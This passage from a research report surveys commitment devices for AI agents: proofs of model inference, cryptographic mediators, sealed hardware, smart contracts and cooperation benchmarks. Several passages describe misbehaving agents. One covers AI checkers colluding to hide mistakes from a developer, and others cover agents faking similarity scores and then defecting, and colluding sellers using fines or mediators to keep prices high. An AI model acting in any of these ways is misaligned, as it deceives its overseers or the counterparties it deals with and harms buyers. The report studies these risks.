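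The table compares FlashProve and Sable with an older system, zkLLM. The FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and the zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
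| Proving speed | 388 seconds per inference | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Computation compared with running the model | Not reported | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Proof size | 0.18 MB | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 17–21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different hardware and proved slightly different things. Solberg puts the cost of Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. At that rate, a proof for an agent that reads and writes a million tokens before a decision would cost about $16, which is affordable for a large contract but not for a five-cent service.

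Checking only part of the computation takes much less work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that reveals the values along a path through the network. The prover needs only milliseconds, although the proof is larger than zkLLM's.

### What a proof leaves open

The model in the proof may differ slightly from the one that people have tested. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. Sable therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted Qwen2.5 and the original have the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. Two other models' scores on standard benchmarks fell by less than two percentage points after conversion.

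A company could also rerun its agent until it gave a convenient answer, then prove only that answer. Sable prevents this by deriving the random seed from a number that the client supplies. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. According to Solberg, its default proof covers only one token, which must be the model's most likely choice, and an optional setting checks every token in a reply by a looser standard. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from unmodified commercial systems, including their random sampling, but needed 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

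Too many proofs can also reveal a private model's weights. Sable's would expose them after about 20,000, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights for roughly 16 million requests, after which the company has to make a new commitment.

A proof about one answer doesn't show what the model would do with another prompt, or that the company will act on the answer. In the slot trade, B needs proof that A's model read the published strategy and chose to transfer, and something to carry out the transfer. A smart contract could hold A's token and send it to B once it has checked the proof. But a 141 MB proof is far too large for most blockchains, so someone would have to check it elsewhere and report the result. Solberg plans to shrink the proofs by proving that the check succeeded.

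Companies may also want to promise that they trained an agent in a certain way, for instance to cooperate. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) studies proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters. In a 512-token test, proving the steps it covers took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest.

### Replacing a mediator with messages

A mediator may have its own reasons to cheat. In an example from Sun and colleagues, two drivers at a crossing follow a mediator's random signals. If the mediator is honest, each driver gets an average payoff of 4.3. A driver who always had right of way would get 7 and the other would get 2, so one driver could offer the mediator a bribe of up to 2.7 per crossing. Because the signals are supposed to be random, the other driver could not prove cheating from any single signal, although a long run of bad luck would look suspicious.

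The drivers could instead toss a coin by exchanging messages. Each picks 0 or 1, adds a long random string and sends the other a hash of the two together. They then reveal what they hashed, and the first driver has right of way if the numbers match. Neither can control the outcome alone, but the driver who reveals second already knows the outcome and may refuse to continue. They can fix this by agreeing that a driver who goes silent loses the toss.

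More complicated mediators also have to process private information. Say three companies want to know the total of their secret offers, which are 5, 8 and 12. The first splits its 5 into three random parts that add up to 5, such as 20, −18 and 3. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. The other two do the same. Each company then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the sum. The announced sums add up to 25, and nobody has seen anyone else's offer.

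This simple version fails if a company lies about its sum. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson proved that players with private channels can compute any function correctly, without a trusted party, as long as fewer than a third of them are dishonest. Rabin and Ben-Or soon raised the limit to just under half for players who can also broadcast.

Those results assume that the remaining players are honest, not just self-interested. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern studied groups in which up to *k* players may collude for gain and up to *t* others may behave in any way. They proved that *n* players can replace a mediator by exchanging messages if *n* is greater than 3*k* + 3*t*. A group therefore needs at least ten members to tolerate two colluders and one unpredictable player. Eight are enough if the payoffs are known and the others can punish cheating. Two agents are too few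 for either result, but they can come very close to replacing a mediator if they can verify each other's signatures and neither has enough computing power to break the cryptography.

These mediators only compute something or give advice, which isn't enough for cooperation in the slot trade. To replace a mediator that *acts* for the agents, you also need something that can carry out the result, such as a contract that holds both tokens.

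### Negotiating inside sealed hardware

A TEE can also act as a mediator that deletes the information it receives. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the sale of an invention. Suppose an idea is worth 10 with an investor's help and 4 if the inventor develops it alone. Without the TEE, the investor won't pay before hearing the idea and could use it for free afterwards, so the inventor reveals nothing and gets 4, and the investor gets nothing.

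In the proposal, each side has an AI agent that bargains inside a TEE. If both agents accept a price, the program releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise, it deletes everything. The inventor's agent can now safely reveal the idea. If the agents split the gain of 6 equally, the inventor gets 7 and the investor gets 3. The investor can limit the damage from a mistake by giving its agent a budget, and the inventor's agent can reject a price that is too low.

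Since TEEs are not perfectly secure, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret across hardware from different providers, so that at least *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each colluder has a probability *p* of being the one that exposes the theft, and each must pay a penalty *C* if anyone does. The theft goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, in which case the colluders share the secret's value. Theft doesn't pay if the value is at most

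*kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With a penalty of $1 million each, this gives the following limits:

| Colluders needed | Safe value if *p* = 10% | Safe value if *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.11 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $21 million |
| 5 | $3.5 million | $155 million |

The inventor can reveal only part of a more valuable invention. The limits rise quickly with the number of providers because the formula treats each provider's risk of exposure as independent. This assumption may be too optimistic if several providers use chips with the same flaw, since one attacker could then breach them all.

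When the hardware is secure, the agents also have to behave as though it is. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's questions about ten inventions. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.30 |
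| It is in a TEE | 0.45 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation. A successful attestation had mixed effects, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowering GPT-4o's by 0.53. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, agents that could negotiate in a simulated sealed environment formed fewer and weaker alliances.

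Bottazzi and Park conclude that models detect danger more reliably than safety. But none of the agents was running in a TEE, and the attestation was only a message from a tool, so some caution was reasonable. It may be better for each principal to check the attestation with ordinary software and give its agent the secret only if the check succeeds. The agent would still have to follow an instruction to speak freely.

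### What a smart contract depends on

A smart contract replaces one trusted party with several things that can go wrong, including its data feed. Suppose a feed reports whatever a majority of five people say, and each has put down a deposit of 10 that they lose if caught lying. Someone can buy a false report by paying three of them slightly more than 10 each, or just over 30 in total, which is well worth paying if contracts worth 100 rely on the feed. The deposits have to be large enough to make bribery unprofitable given the total value that relies on the feed, and no single contract can control that total.

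Whoever assembles a block can also exploit the order of transactions. Sun and colleagues treat this party as a mediator with interests of its own. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a seller who sees bids of 12 and 8 can add a fake bid of 11.99, so the winner pays 11.99 instead of 8. Bidders can prevent this by submitting hashes of their bids and revealing the bids after the deadline. Everyone who submits a hash also puts down a deposit, which they lose if they don't reveal their bid.

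The code may also fail to do what its authors intended. The best-known example is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In spring 2016 it raised ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million. In June, someone used a mistake in the code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The contract ran as written, but almost none of the investors had meant to agree to terms that allowed this withdrawal.

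A built-in delay kept the thief from spending the ether for several weeks. In July, most of the people running Ethereum's computers installed software that moved the ether to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim their money. A minority refused because they believed nobody should rewrite a ledger to undo what a contract had done. They kept running the original version, now called Ethereum Classic.

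The people who run a ledger can overturn a contract if enough of them agree. They are unlikely to do this for a trade between two companies, so small commitments may be more reliable than very large ones. If the ledger splits in two, both versions can contain a copy of the same contract. If the contract holds a token for computing time, the data centre has to decide which copy to honour.

### Searching the code for mistakes

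AI makes mistakes in contracts much easier to find. In December 2025, Anthropic published a test of ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020. In simulations, the models together found working attacks on about half of them. Two models also searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two flaws. The search cost about as much as an attacker could have stolen. Models have improved a great deal since then, so such searches are probably more profitable now.

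Developers can use the same models to check a contract before they publish it. But a contract that nobody can change afterwards also has to withstand attacks using every later model, and attackers need to succeed only once. This matters most for commitments that last for years.

A machine-checked proof offers a stronger guarantee because it can show that a contract meets a specification for every possible input. Such proofs used to take experts a long time, but AI agents can now write most of them, as they did for the theory of Duclaux and colleagues. The specification can still leave out something important. A proof that an escrow contract always pays the right party wouldn't rule out the side contracts described earlier, because those change what the parties want to do without changing the escrow contract's code.

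The program can also differ from what was proved. Anthropic's team proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol is sound, and Pogorelec reports that the release includes a slow verifier covered by that proof. The team does not guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the running code match, and it has not formally verified the prover. A mistake in the prover shouldn't cause a correct verifier to accept a false claim, but it could reveal the weights.

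### Evidence from real attackers

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers on cooperative AI should learn from blockchains, because commitment devices there have faced real opponents with millions or billions of dollars at stake. These opponents have tried to defeat the devices through bribery, delay or trickery, whereas most experiments with mediators or program games assume that the device works.

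One of their examples is a loss of $20 million in April 2023. The attacker was a validator, one of the parties that propose new blocks on Ethereum. Validators must put down a deposit that they can lose if they break the rules, but at the time it was only 32 ether, somewhat less than $60,000. That was enough to discourage ordinary cheating, but not when one block offered a gain hundreds of times larger. A laboratory game with fixed payoffs would not have revealed this weakness.

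This experience is better evidence of how commitment devices fail than of how secure they are. Contracts that survived may have been well designed, or may have held too little money to attract a skilled attacker. The opponents were people and trading programs, not negotiating language models, and the assets were mostly tokens that the ledger controlled. Sun and colleagues present no experiment of their own, and several of them worked for organisations with a stake in blockchains, including Flashbots, Pantera Capital and the Ethereum Foundation.

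They also argue that agents unwilling to reveal their parameters will need a mediator to vouch for them, and that others can bribe this mediator. That was a reasonable concern in 2023, when nobody could prove much about a large model. Now, agents with enough resources can instead prove things about their models without revealing the weights.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Surviving past attacks is also weak evidence of security if attackers suddenly become more capable. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised an immediate switch to post-quantum cryptography for national security systems, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some systems now in use. The NSA did not publish the discoveries. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) infers that they weaken elliptic-curve cryptography, based on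 the algorithms the agency listed to look for. An unnamed source told Schneier that P-256, a widely used curve, was broken. Cryptographers call a system "broken" if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can attack it in practice. The US cybersecurity agency CISA saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

This matters for ledgers because most of them use elliptic curves to check that an asset's owner approved a transfer. Bitcoin and Ethereum use a curve the same size as P-256. Anyone who could work out the secret key of company A's agent could move that agent's token before the trade. A contract that already held the token would still follow its code, but it might accept forged approvals.

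Part of the threat soon became practical. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack the cryptography behind privacy services such as Tornado Cash. The foundation said that the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets were safe. *Buterin* (Halvorsen, 2026) identifies the weak elliptic curve as BN254 and reports that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin no longer considers the validators' cryptography comfortably safe.

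The foundation told Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money because nobody can change the contracts that hold it. Immutability makes a contract a credible commitment, but it also prevents repairs. An agent whose deposit is locked in escrow might not even be able to withdraw it. A long-term contract could include a way to replace its cryptography, but the parties would have to trust whoever controls the replacement.

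Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions and error-correcting codes, so a weakness in elliptic curves wouldn't by itself let anyone forge their proofs. The same is true of the hashes that agents exchange before revealing a bid or a contract. By contrast, zkLLM uses pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's list, and Intel's attestations use signatures based on the elliptic curve P-256.

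Ledgers can switch to other signatures. Baird (2026) reports in *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* that developers are setting out timelines and testing replacements. As with The DAO, the people who run each ledger have to agree to the change, and owners will probably have to move their assets to new keys.

Even a false alarm can weaken a commitment if the deposit is in a cryptocurrency. According to Euronews' *Bitcoin sinks to two-year low after NSA warning on AI and cryptography* (2026), bitcoin's price fell sharply after the warning. In the slot trade, a deposit worth 1.5 prevents defection, but if its value falls by more than a third before noon, both agents will do better by keeping their slots.

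## Experiments comparing the devices with language models

A commitment device helps only agents that can use it. They may have to design a mediator or a contract, recognise a good one and then take part. Several experiments have tested whether language models can do this.

### An early test with penalty contracts

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, let GPT-4 agents sign contracts with penalties. The blockchain research organisation Flashbots sponsored the work and presents it in *FRP-38* as part of an effort to bring cryptocurrency and AI together.

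In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two shops sell the same coconuts, and each sets a low or a high price. Each earns 20 if both prices are low and 10 if both are high. If only one shop sets a high price, it earns 30 and the other earns nothing, so the low price is the cooperative move. Before choosing, an agent can propose that any shop that sets a high price pay the other a fine. In a sample transcript, GPT-4 proposed a fine of 15. With this fine, the low price is better whatever the other shop does. It earns 20 rather than 15 if the other shop's price is low, and 15 rather than 10 if it is high.

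With these contracts, the agents reached mutual cooperation after one round on average. Yan and colleagues report that each agent's earnings tripled from 10 to 30, but the payoffs in their sample prompt allow only 20 each when both cooperate. In the same transcript, GPT-4 produced a good contract but made a mistake about the game. Its plan was to set a low price if the other shop refused the contract, because its reasoning wrongly assumed that a high price would earn nothing.

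The agents had more trouble in a game where four of them collected apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster when there are others nearby, so picking the last few in an area hurts everyone. Contracts that penalised this raised the average harvest by 33%, and the apples lasted 18 rounds instead of 13. But when agents could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, they did worse. GPT-4 agents sometimes agreed to restrictions, then broke them and were penalised. Each version was run only five times, so the exact figures are unreliable.

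### How CoopEval works

The CoopEval benchmark of Tewolde and colleagues keeps the games and models the same and changes only the mechanism. It compares mediation and payment contracts with repetition and reputation in four social dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs of the slot trade.
- In the public goods game, three agents each keep one point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally. Contributing costs an agent 1 and returns 0.5 to each of the three.
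- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a whole-number price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the lower seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the investor pays in and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor nothing.

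The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The prompts told them to maximise their own points. To make it harder for models to repeat a textbook answer, the prompts left out the names of the games and gave the moves neutral labels. Outside the reputation experiments, every possible line-up of models played three times under each mechanism. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

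Under repetition, the same agents have an 80% chance of facing each other again after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents change partners every round and see what their new partner did recently. A fuller version also shows what the partner's previous partners had done before, and so on.

With mediators and contracts, the agents have to create the device themselves:

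1. Each agent proposes a mediator or a contract. A mediator's rule specifies one move for each possible number of delegators. A contract specifies, for each move, a payment that the agent making it receives from the others or pays to them.
2. The agents see all the proposals and approve as many as they like. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
3. If it is a contract, each agent decides whether to sign. The contract takes effect only if all of them do.
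4. The agents play the game. If there is a mediator, they can delegate to it instead of choosing a move.

Under one contract printed with the prompts, an agent receives 18 for cooperating and pays 3 for defecting. If both companies in the slot trade transfer their slots, the payments cancel and each gets 2. If only A transfers, B owes A 21, so A ends up with 21 and B with −18.

### Which mechanisms worked best

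The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone fully cooperates. The last column shows the average after replicator dynamics, in which models with higher payoffs gradually replace the others.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
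| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Payment contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated with any regularity. Contracts have the highest average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. Without that game, contracts would average 0.78 and mediation 0.77. Repetition did best in the trust game, so the ranking depends a good deal on which games the benchmark includes.

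Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the other agent cooperates too but risky otherwise. Full cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 5. Agents averaged 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediators, 4.8 with repetition and 4.9 or more with reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B accounted for much of the shortfall under contracts, which may have been too complicated for them.

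Under replicator dynamics without a mechanism, GPT-4o lost share to models that always defected, and most of the little cooperation there was disappeared. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that made poor use of the mechanism lost share instead. Under mediation, GPT-4o initially averaged 0.24, compared with 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. Competition between agents could therefore increase cooperation once a suitable mechanism is in place. But the simulation only changes the shares of six existing models, so it can't predict what would happen if someone trained a new model to exploit the others.

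### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

In theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, as the theorem in the first section states, though reputation requires the fuller record. In the proof for mediators, every agent proposes a mediator that cooperates if everyone delegates and defects otherwise, approves only that one, and delegates if it wins. If any other mediator wins, every agent defects. No agent can gain by departing from this plan while the others follow it. The proof for contracts is similar, with payments large enough to make cooperation the dominant move. For repetition, the experiment's 80% chance of another round exceeds the 50% that the slot trade requires.

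The theorem doesn't guarantee that language models will find such a plan or expect others to follow it. Some of the proposed mediators were badly designed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposals made universal delegation a Nash equilibrium. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. One easy mistake is to have the mediator cooperate on behalf of a lone delegator, as a mediator printed with the prompts does. In the slot trade, an agent could then get 3 by staying out and keeping its slot, but only 2 by delegating. Voting reduced the effect of bad proposals, because a single good one was often enough for everyone.

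Contracts for the trust game were especially hard to design. Most models made cooperation stable in only 50–67% of their proposals, although Claude did so in 83%. This may be because the trust game requires larger payments. In the slot trade, cooperation is stable if a contract pays at least 1 more for cooperating than for defecting. In the trust game, the difference has to be at least 10, which is as much as either side earns from full cooperation, because the partner gains 10 by keeping the proceeds.

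GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often didn't delegate to mediators, even when the winning proposal was good. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". If a mediator cooperates only when everyone delegates, one agent that doesn't delegate ends cooperation for the whole group. At least one of these two models is in 20 of the 36 possible two-player line-ups, but in 152 of the 216 three-player line-ups. This probably helps explain why mediation did so poorly in the public goods game. An agent that defects by mistake does less harm under a good contract that everyone has signed, because the others are compensated and still do best by cooperating.

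Those payments can also make the results very unequal. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would get from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, although its average varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Some principals may therefore wish their agent hadn't signed, even when the average across all models is high.

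Reputation produced the largest gap between theory and practice. The proof requires the fuller record because an agent has to know whether its partner defected to exploit someone or to punish a defector. But the models cooperated less when they had the fuller record. They even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that mechanisms may differ in how easily models can work out what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate, whereas models have to interpret a list of past moves. Tewolde also cautions that the benchmark tests particular versions of each mechanism. Agents could vote on mediators and contracts, but had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour under reputation. A reputation mechanism that let them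 agree on this might have scored higher.

### What the benchmark leaves out

CoopEval assumes that enforcement is perfect and free. The mediator always follows its rule, and agents always receive the payments they are owed. Contracts can also depend on every move that matters, unlike those in the earlier experiments with hidden effort.

The benchmark doesn't test deposits, contracts that respond to other contracts, or agents that read each other's code. Because its contracts can't respond to each other, an agent can't gain an advantage by committing first, as it could on a blockchain. Language models have played games with readable code in separate experiments, but with different instructions and opponents, so their cooperation rates aren't comparable with the scores in the table.

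The games are also small, with two or three players who know all the payoffs and choose among at most four basic moves. Real agents would often have to work out what the other side wants and which terms they could enforce. Cooperation between the players never harms outsiders, so the benchmark cannot distinguish useful cooperation from collusion by a cartel.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably make fewer of the mistakes described above, which should help mediation in particular. But a model better at designing contracts may also be better at designing ones that favour its own principal.

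### Newer models and similarity scores

Newer models don't cooperate by default either. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. All except GPT-4o defected almost every time in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each model then received a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other agent was to it. Six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%.

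A simple calculation shows why similarity between the agents might matter. Suppose both agents in the slot trade plan to transfer, but A's agent considers keeping its slot. If B's agent would make the same change with probability *b*, A's expected payoff from keeping the slot is *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*. This is less than the 2 A would get if both agents transferred, provided *b* is above one half. The argument treats an agent's choice as evidence about what the other will choose. Many decision theorists reject this, because A's choice doesn't *cause* B's agent to do anything.

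Kundu and colleagues also calculated scores from models' answers to existing tests. With scores from a personality test or a set of moral dilemmas, agents achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. They rank this result second among the mechanisms in CoopEval, just above mediation, but they appear to compare a result from the Prisoner's Dilemma with averages across four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, mediation scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77, so both would rank higher.

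Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores even when the prompt said the scores came from random dice rolls or coin tosses. An agent could exploit this by making up a high score and then defecting. A similarity score doesn't bind anyone, so it can justify cooperation only if it is evidence of how the other agent will act.

### A marketplace with saboteurs

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 had to trade to earn anything. Each agent could produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own.

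Ng and Shen compared eight conditions, including mediation, contracts, reputation, fines and communication alone, over 200 rounds. They gradually added saboteurs that followed fixed rules, up to 16. Mediation worked best. As in CoopEval, the agents proposed designs for a mediator and voted on them, but Ng and Shen's agents could decide separately for each trade whether to delegate to it.

The contracts may have been weaker than those in CoopEval because the penalty for breaking one was always 6, while agents in CoopEval could choose larger payments. Each traded unit was worth 3, so an agent that withheld three units and traded them elsewhere could gain up to 9, more than the penalty.

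Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediated market with saboteurs that ran on a language model. They revised the saboteurs' instructions to increase the damage, and the most damaging of six versions reduced honest agents' earnings by 13.3%. The market never collapsed. But all the honest agents ran on the same model, and the simulation ran the mediator, so nobody could bribe the mediator or take it over.

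Wyse and colleagues had agents negotiate their own contracts, in forms ranging from formal terms to ordinary language, and found that the agents performed poorly when the two sides' situations differed. This is consistent with the trust game results, where models also had trouble with contracts. The trust game is the only one of the four dilemmas in which the players have different roles.

### When the enforcer cheats

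In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) dropped the assumption that enforcement is honest. They simulated a town where agents could steal, fight and set fire to buildings. All the agents ran on a Grok model because a Grok population had been the most violent in an earlier simulation of this kind.

In one study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the system that enforced the rules. There were no crimes when this host was honest, but when it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, but upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents.

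In the alternative setup, every organisation kept a copy of a shared record of signed actions and checked each new action against the rules. An action that broke the rules had no effect, like a move that a smart contract rules out. The same attempts at cheating produced no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. Two of the three authors designed the protocol behind this record, and the agents had no way to attack it. However, Hyland-Wood and colleagues published their plans before the main runs, along with their code and data.

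They also tested penalties for crimes that had already happened. With a shared record, 92% of victims' reports could be proved, compared with 42% from witnesses alone. But the penalties didn't change the behaviour of the agents that received them. In half of cases, a punished agent committed another crime within one simulated hour. Most of the penalties went to a single agent whose prompt encouraged it to offend, so this may be weak evidence about ordinary agents. Still, it illustrates an assumption behind deposits, which deter only agents that care about losing them.

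The other agents could have tried to remove the cheating organisation's agents, but none proposed it, and they kept filing complaints that the host ignored. At least in this simulation, agents did not notice that their enforcer was corrupt or look for another, so their principals would have had to check it for them.

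## How each device can support collusion

In CoopEval's games, cooperation among the players cannot harm anyone outside the game, but in real markets it can. Collusion is cooperation among agents at the expense of outsiders, such as buyers, or of the people meant to supervise them. Commitment devices can support collusion just as well as welcome cooperation, because they depend only on what the players stand to gain or lose.

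### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose companies A and B sell computing time to the public instead of swapping slots. Each company's agent sets a price of $1 or $2 per hour. Buyers want 4,000 hours in total if the lowest price is $1, and 3,000 if it is $2. They all go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. A seller with any customers spends $1,000 to run its machines.

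If both charge $1, each sells 2,000 hours and earns $1,000 after costs. If both charge $2, each sells 1,500 hours and earns $2,000. If only one charges $1, it sells all 4,000 hours and earns $3,000, while the other earns nothing. In thousands of dollars, these payoffs are the same as in the slot trade, and charging $2 is the cooperative move.

Suppose 3,000 of the hours are worth $3 each to the buyers and the other 1,000 are worth $1.50 each. At a price of $1, the buyers gain 3,000 × $2 + 1,000 × $0.50 = $6,500. At $2, they buy only the more valuable hours and gain $3,000.

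| Gains in thousands of dollars | Seller A | Seller B | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1 | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Only A charges $1 | 3 | 0 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Only B charges $1 | 0 | 3 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Both charge $2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

If both sellers raise their price to $2, they gain $2,000 between them, but the buyers lose $3,500. The $1,500 difference is the value of the 1,000 hours that nobody uses any more. The price rise is a Pareto improvement for the two sellers, but it gives the lowest total in the table.

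Since the buyers lose more than the sellers gain, they could in principle pay the sellers to keep prices low. But each buyer would prefer to let the others pay, so the buyers have their own cooperation problem.

Agents can use an agreed fine to keep prices low or high. In Yan and colleagues' coconut experiment, GPT-4 agents agreed on a fine for high prices, which also suited the customers. Colluding sellers would instead agree on a fine for low prices.

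*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats collusion as one of three basic ways in which groups of AI systems can fail, along with miscoordination and conflict. It also covers collusion outside markets. For instance, if a developer uses one AI system to check another's work, the check is useful only if the two don't cooperate to hide mistakes. If they do, they harm the developer, as colluding sellers harm buyers.

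### A mediator that sets rents

A mediator could offer to set both sellers' prices at $2 if both delegate, and to set the price at $1 for a seller that delegates alone. Delegating is then weakly dominant, as in the slot trade. A company that supplies pricing software to competitors can play a similar role.

The best-known example is RealPage, whose software helps US landlords set rents. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) calls it the largest provider of such software for ordinary apartment buildings. Two of its products used confidential data collected from landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, to recommend rents to competing landlords. The department also alleged that special rules in the software overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents, and that both RealPage and the landlords knew the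 software would align the landlords' prices.

Unlike the mediators described earlier, this software gave recommendations, although landlords could set it to accept them automatically. Advice cannot sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. But landlords compete with the same rivals for years, and this repetition may have given them an incentive to cooperate.

The arrangement also gave prosecutors contracts to challenge, because every landlord had signed one with RealPage. The department argued that these separate contracts amounted to unlawful agreements to share information and align prices.

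RealPage and the department settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*. The main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use confidential data from competing properties, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
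- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and must set their own conditions for accepting recommendations automatically.
- Any limit on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

RealPage paid no damages under this deal and admitted no wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a separate lawsuit by renters ended with a settlement of nearly $360 million, which a court had approved by early November 2026. The defendants denied wrongdoing. Both settlements offer limited guidance on other mediators because neither required a court to decide whether the software had broken the law. Some states are still pursuing their own claims. A jury in the District of Columbia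 was due to hear that city's case in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge cancelled the date.

### Cartels that enforce themselves

If a member of a cartel cheats, the others cannot sue, because courts don't enforce illegal contracts. Cartel members therefore lack what Schelling called the "right" to be sued. A smart contract could replace that right, since it runs whether or not the agreement is legal.

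*Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (Schrepel, 2019) describes several hypothetical cartels. In one, a blockchain automatically records each member's prices for all the members to see. In another, a smart contract expels any company that sells at 20% below the agreed price for more than a week. Smart contracts could also divide the profits through automatic payments. Schrepel cites research showing that about half of cartels collapse because of internal conflicts, which mainly arise after someone cheats. A device that deters cheating could therefore help cartels last longer.

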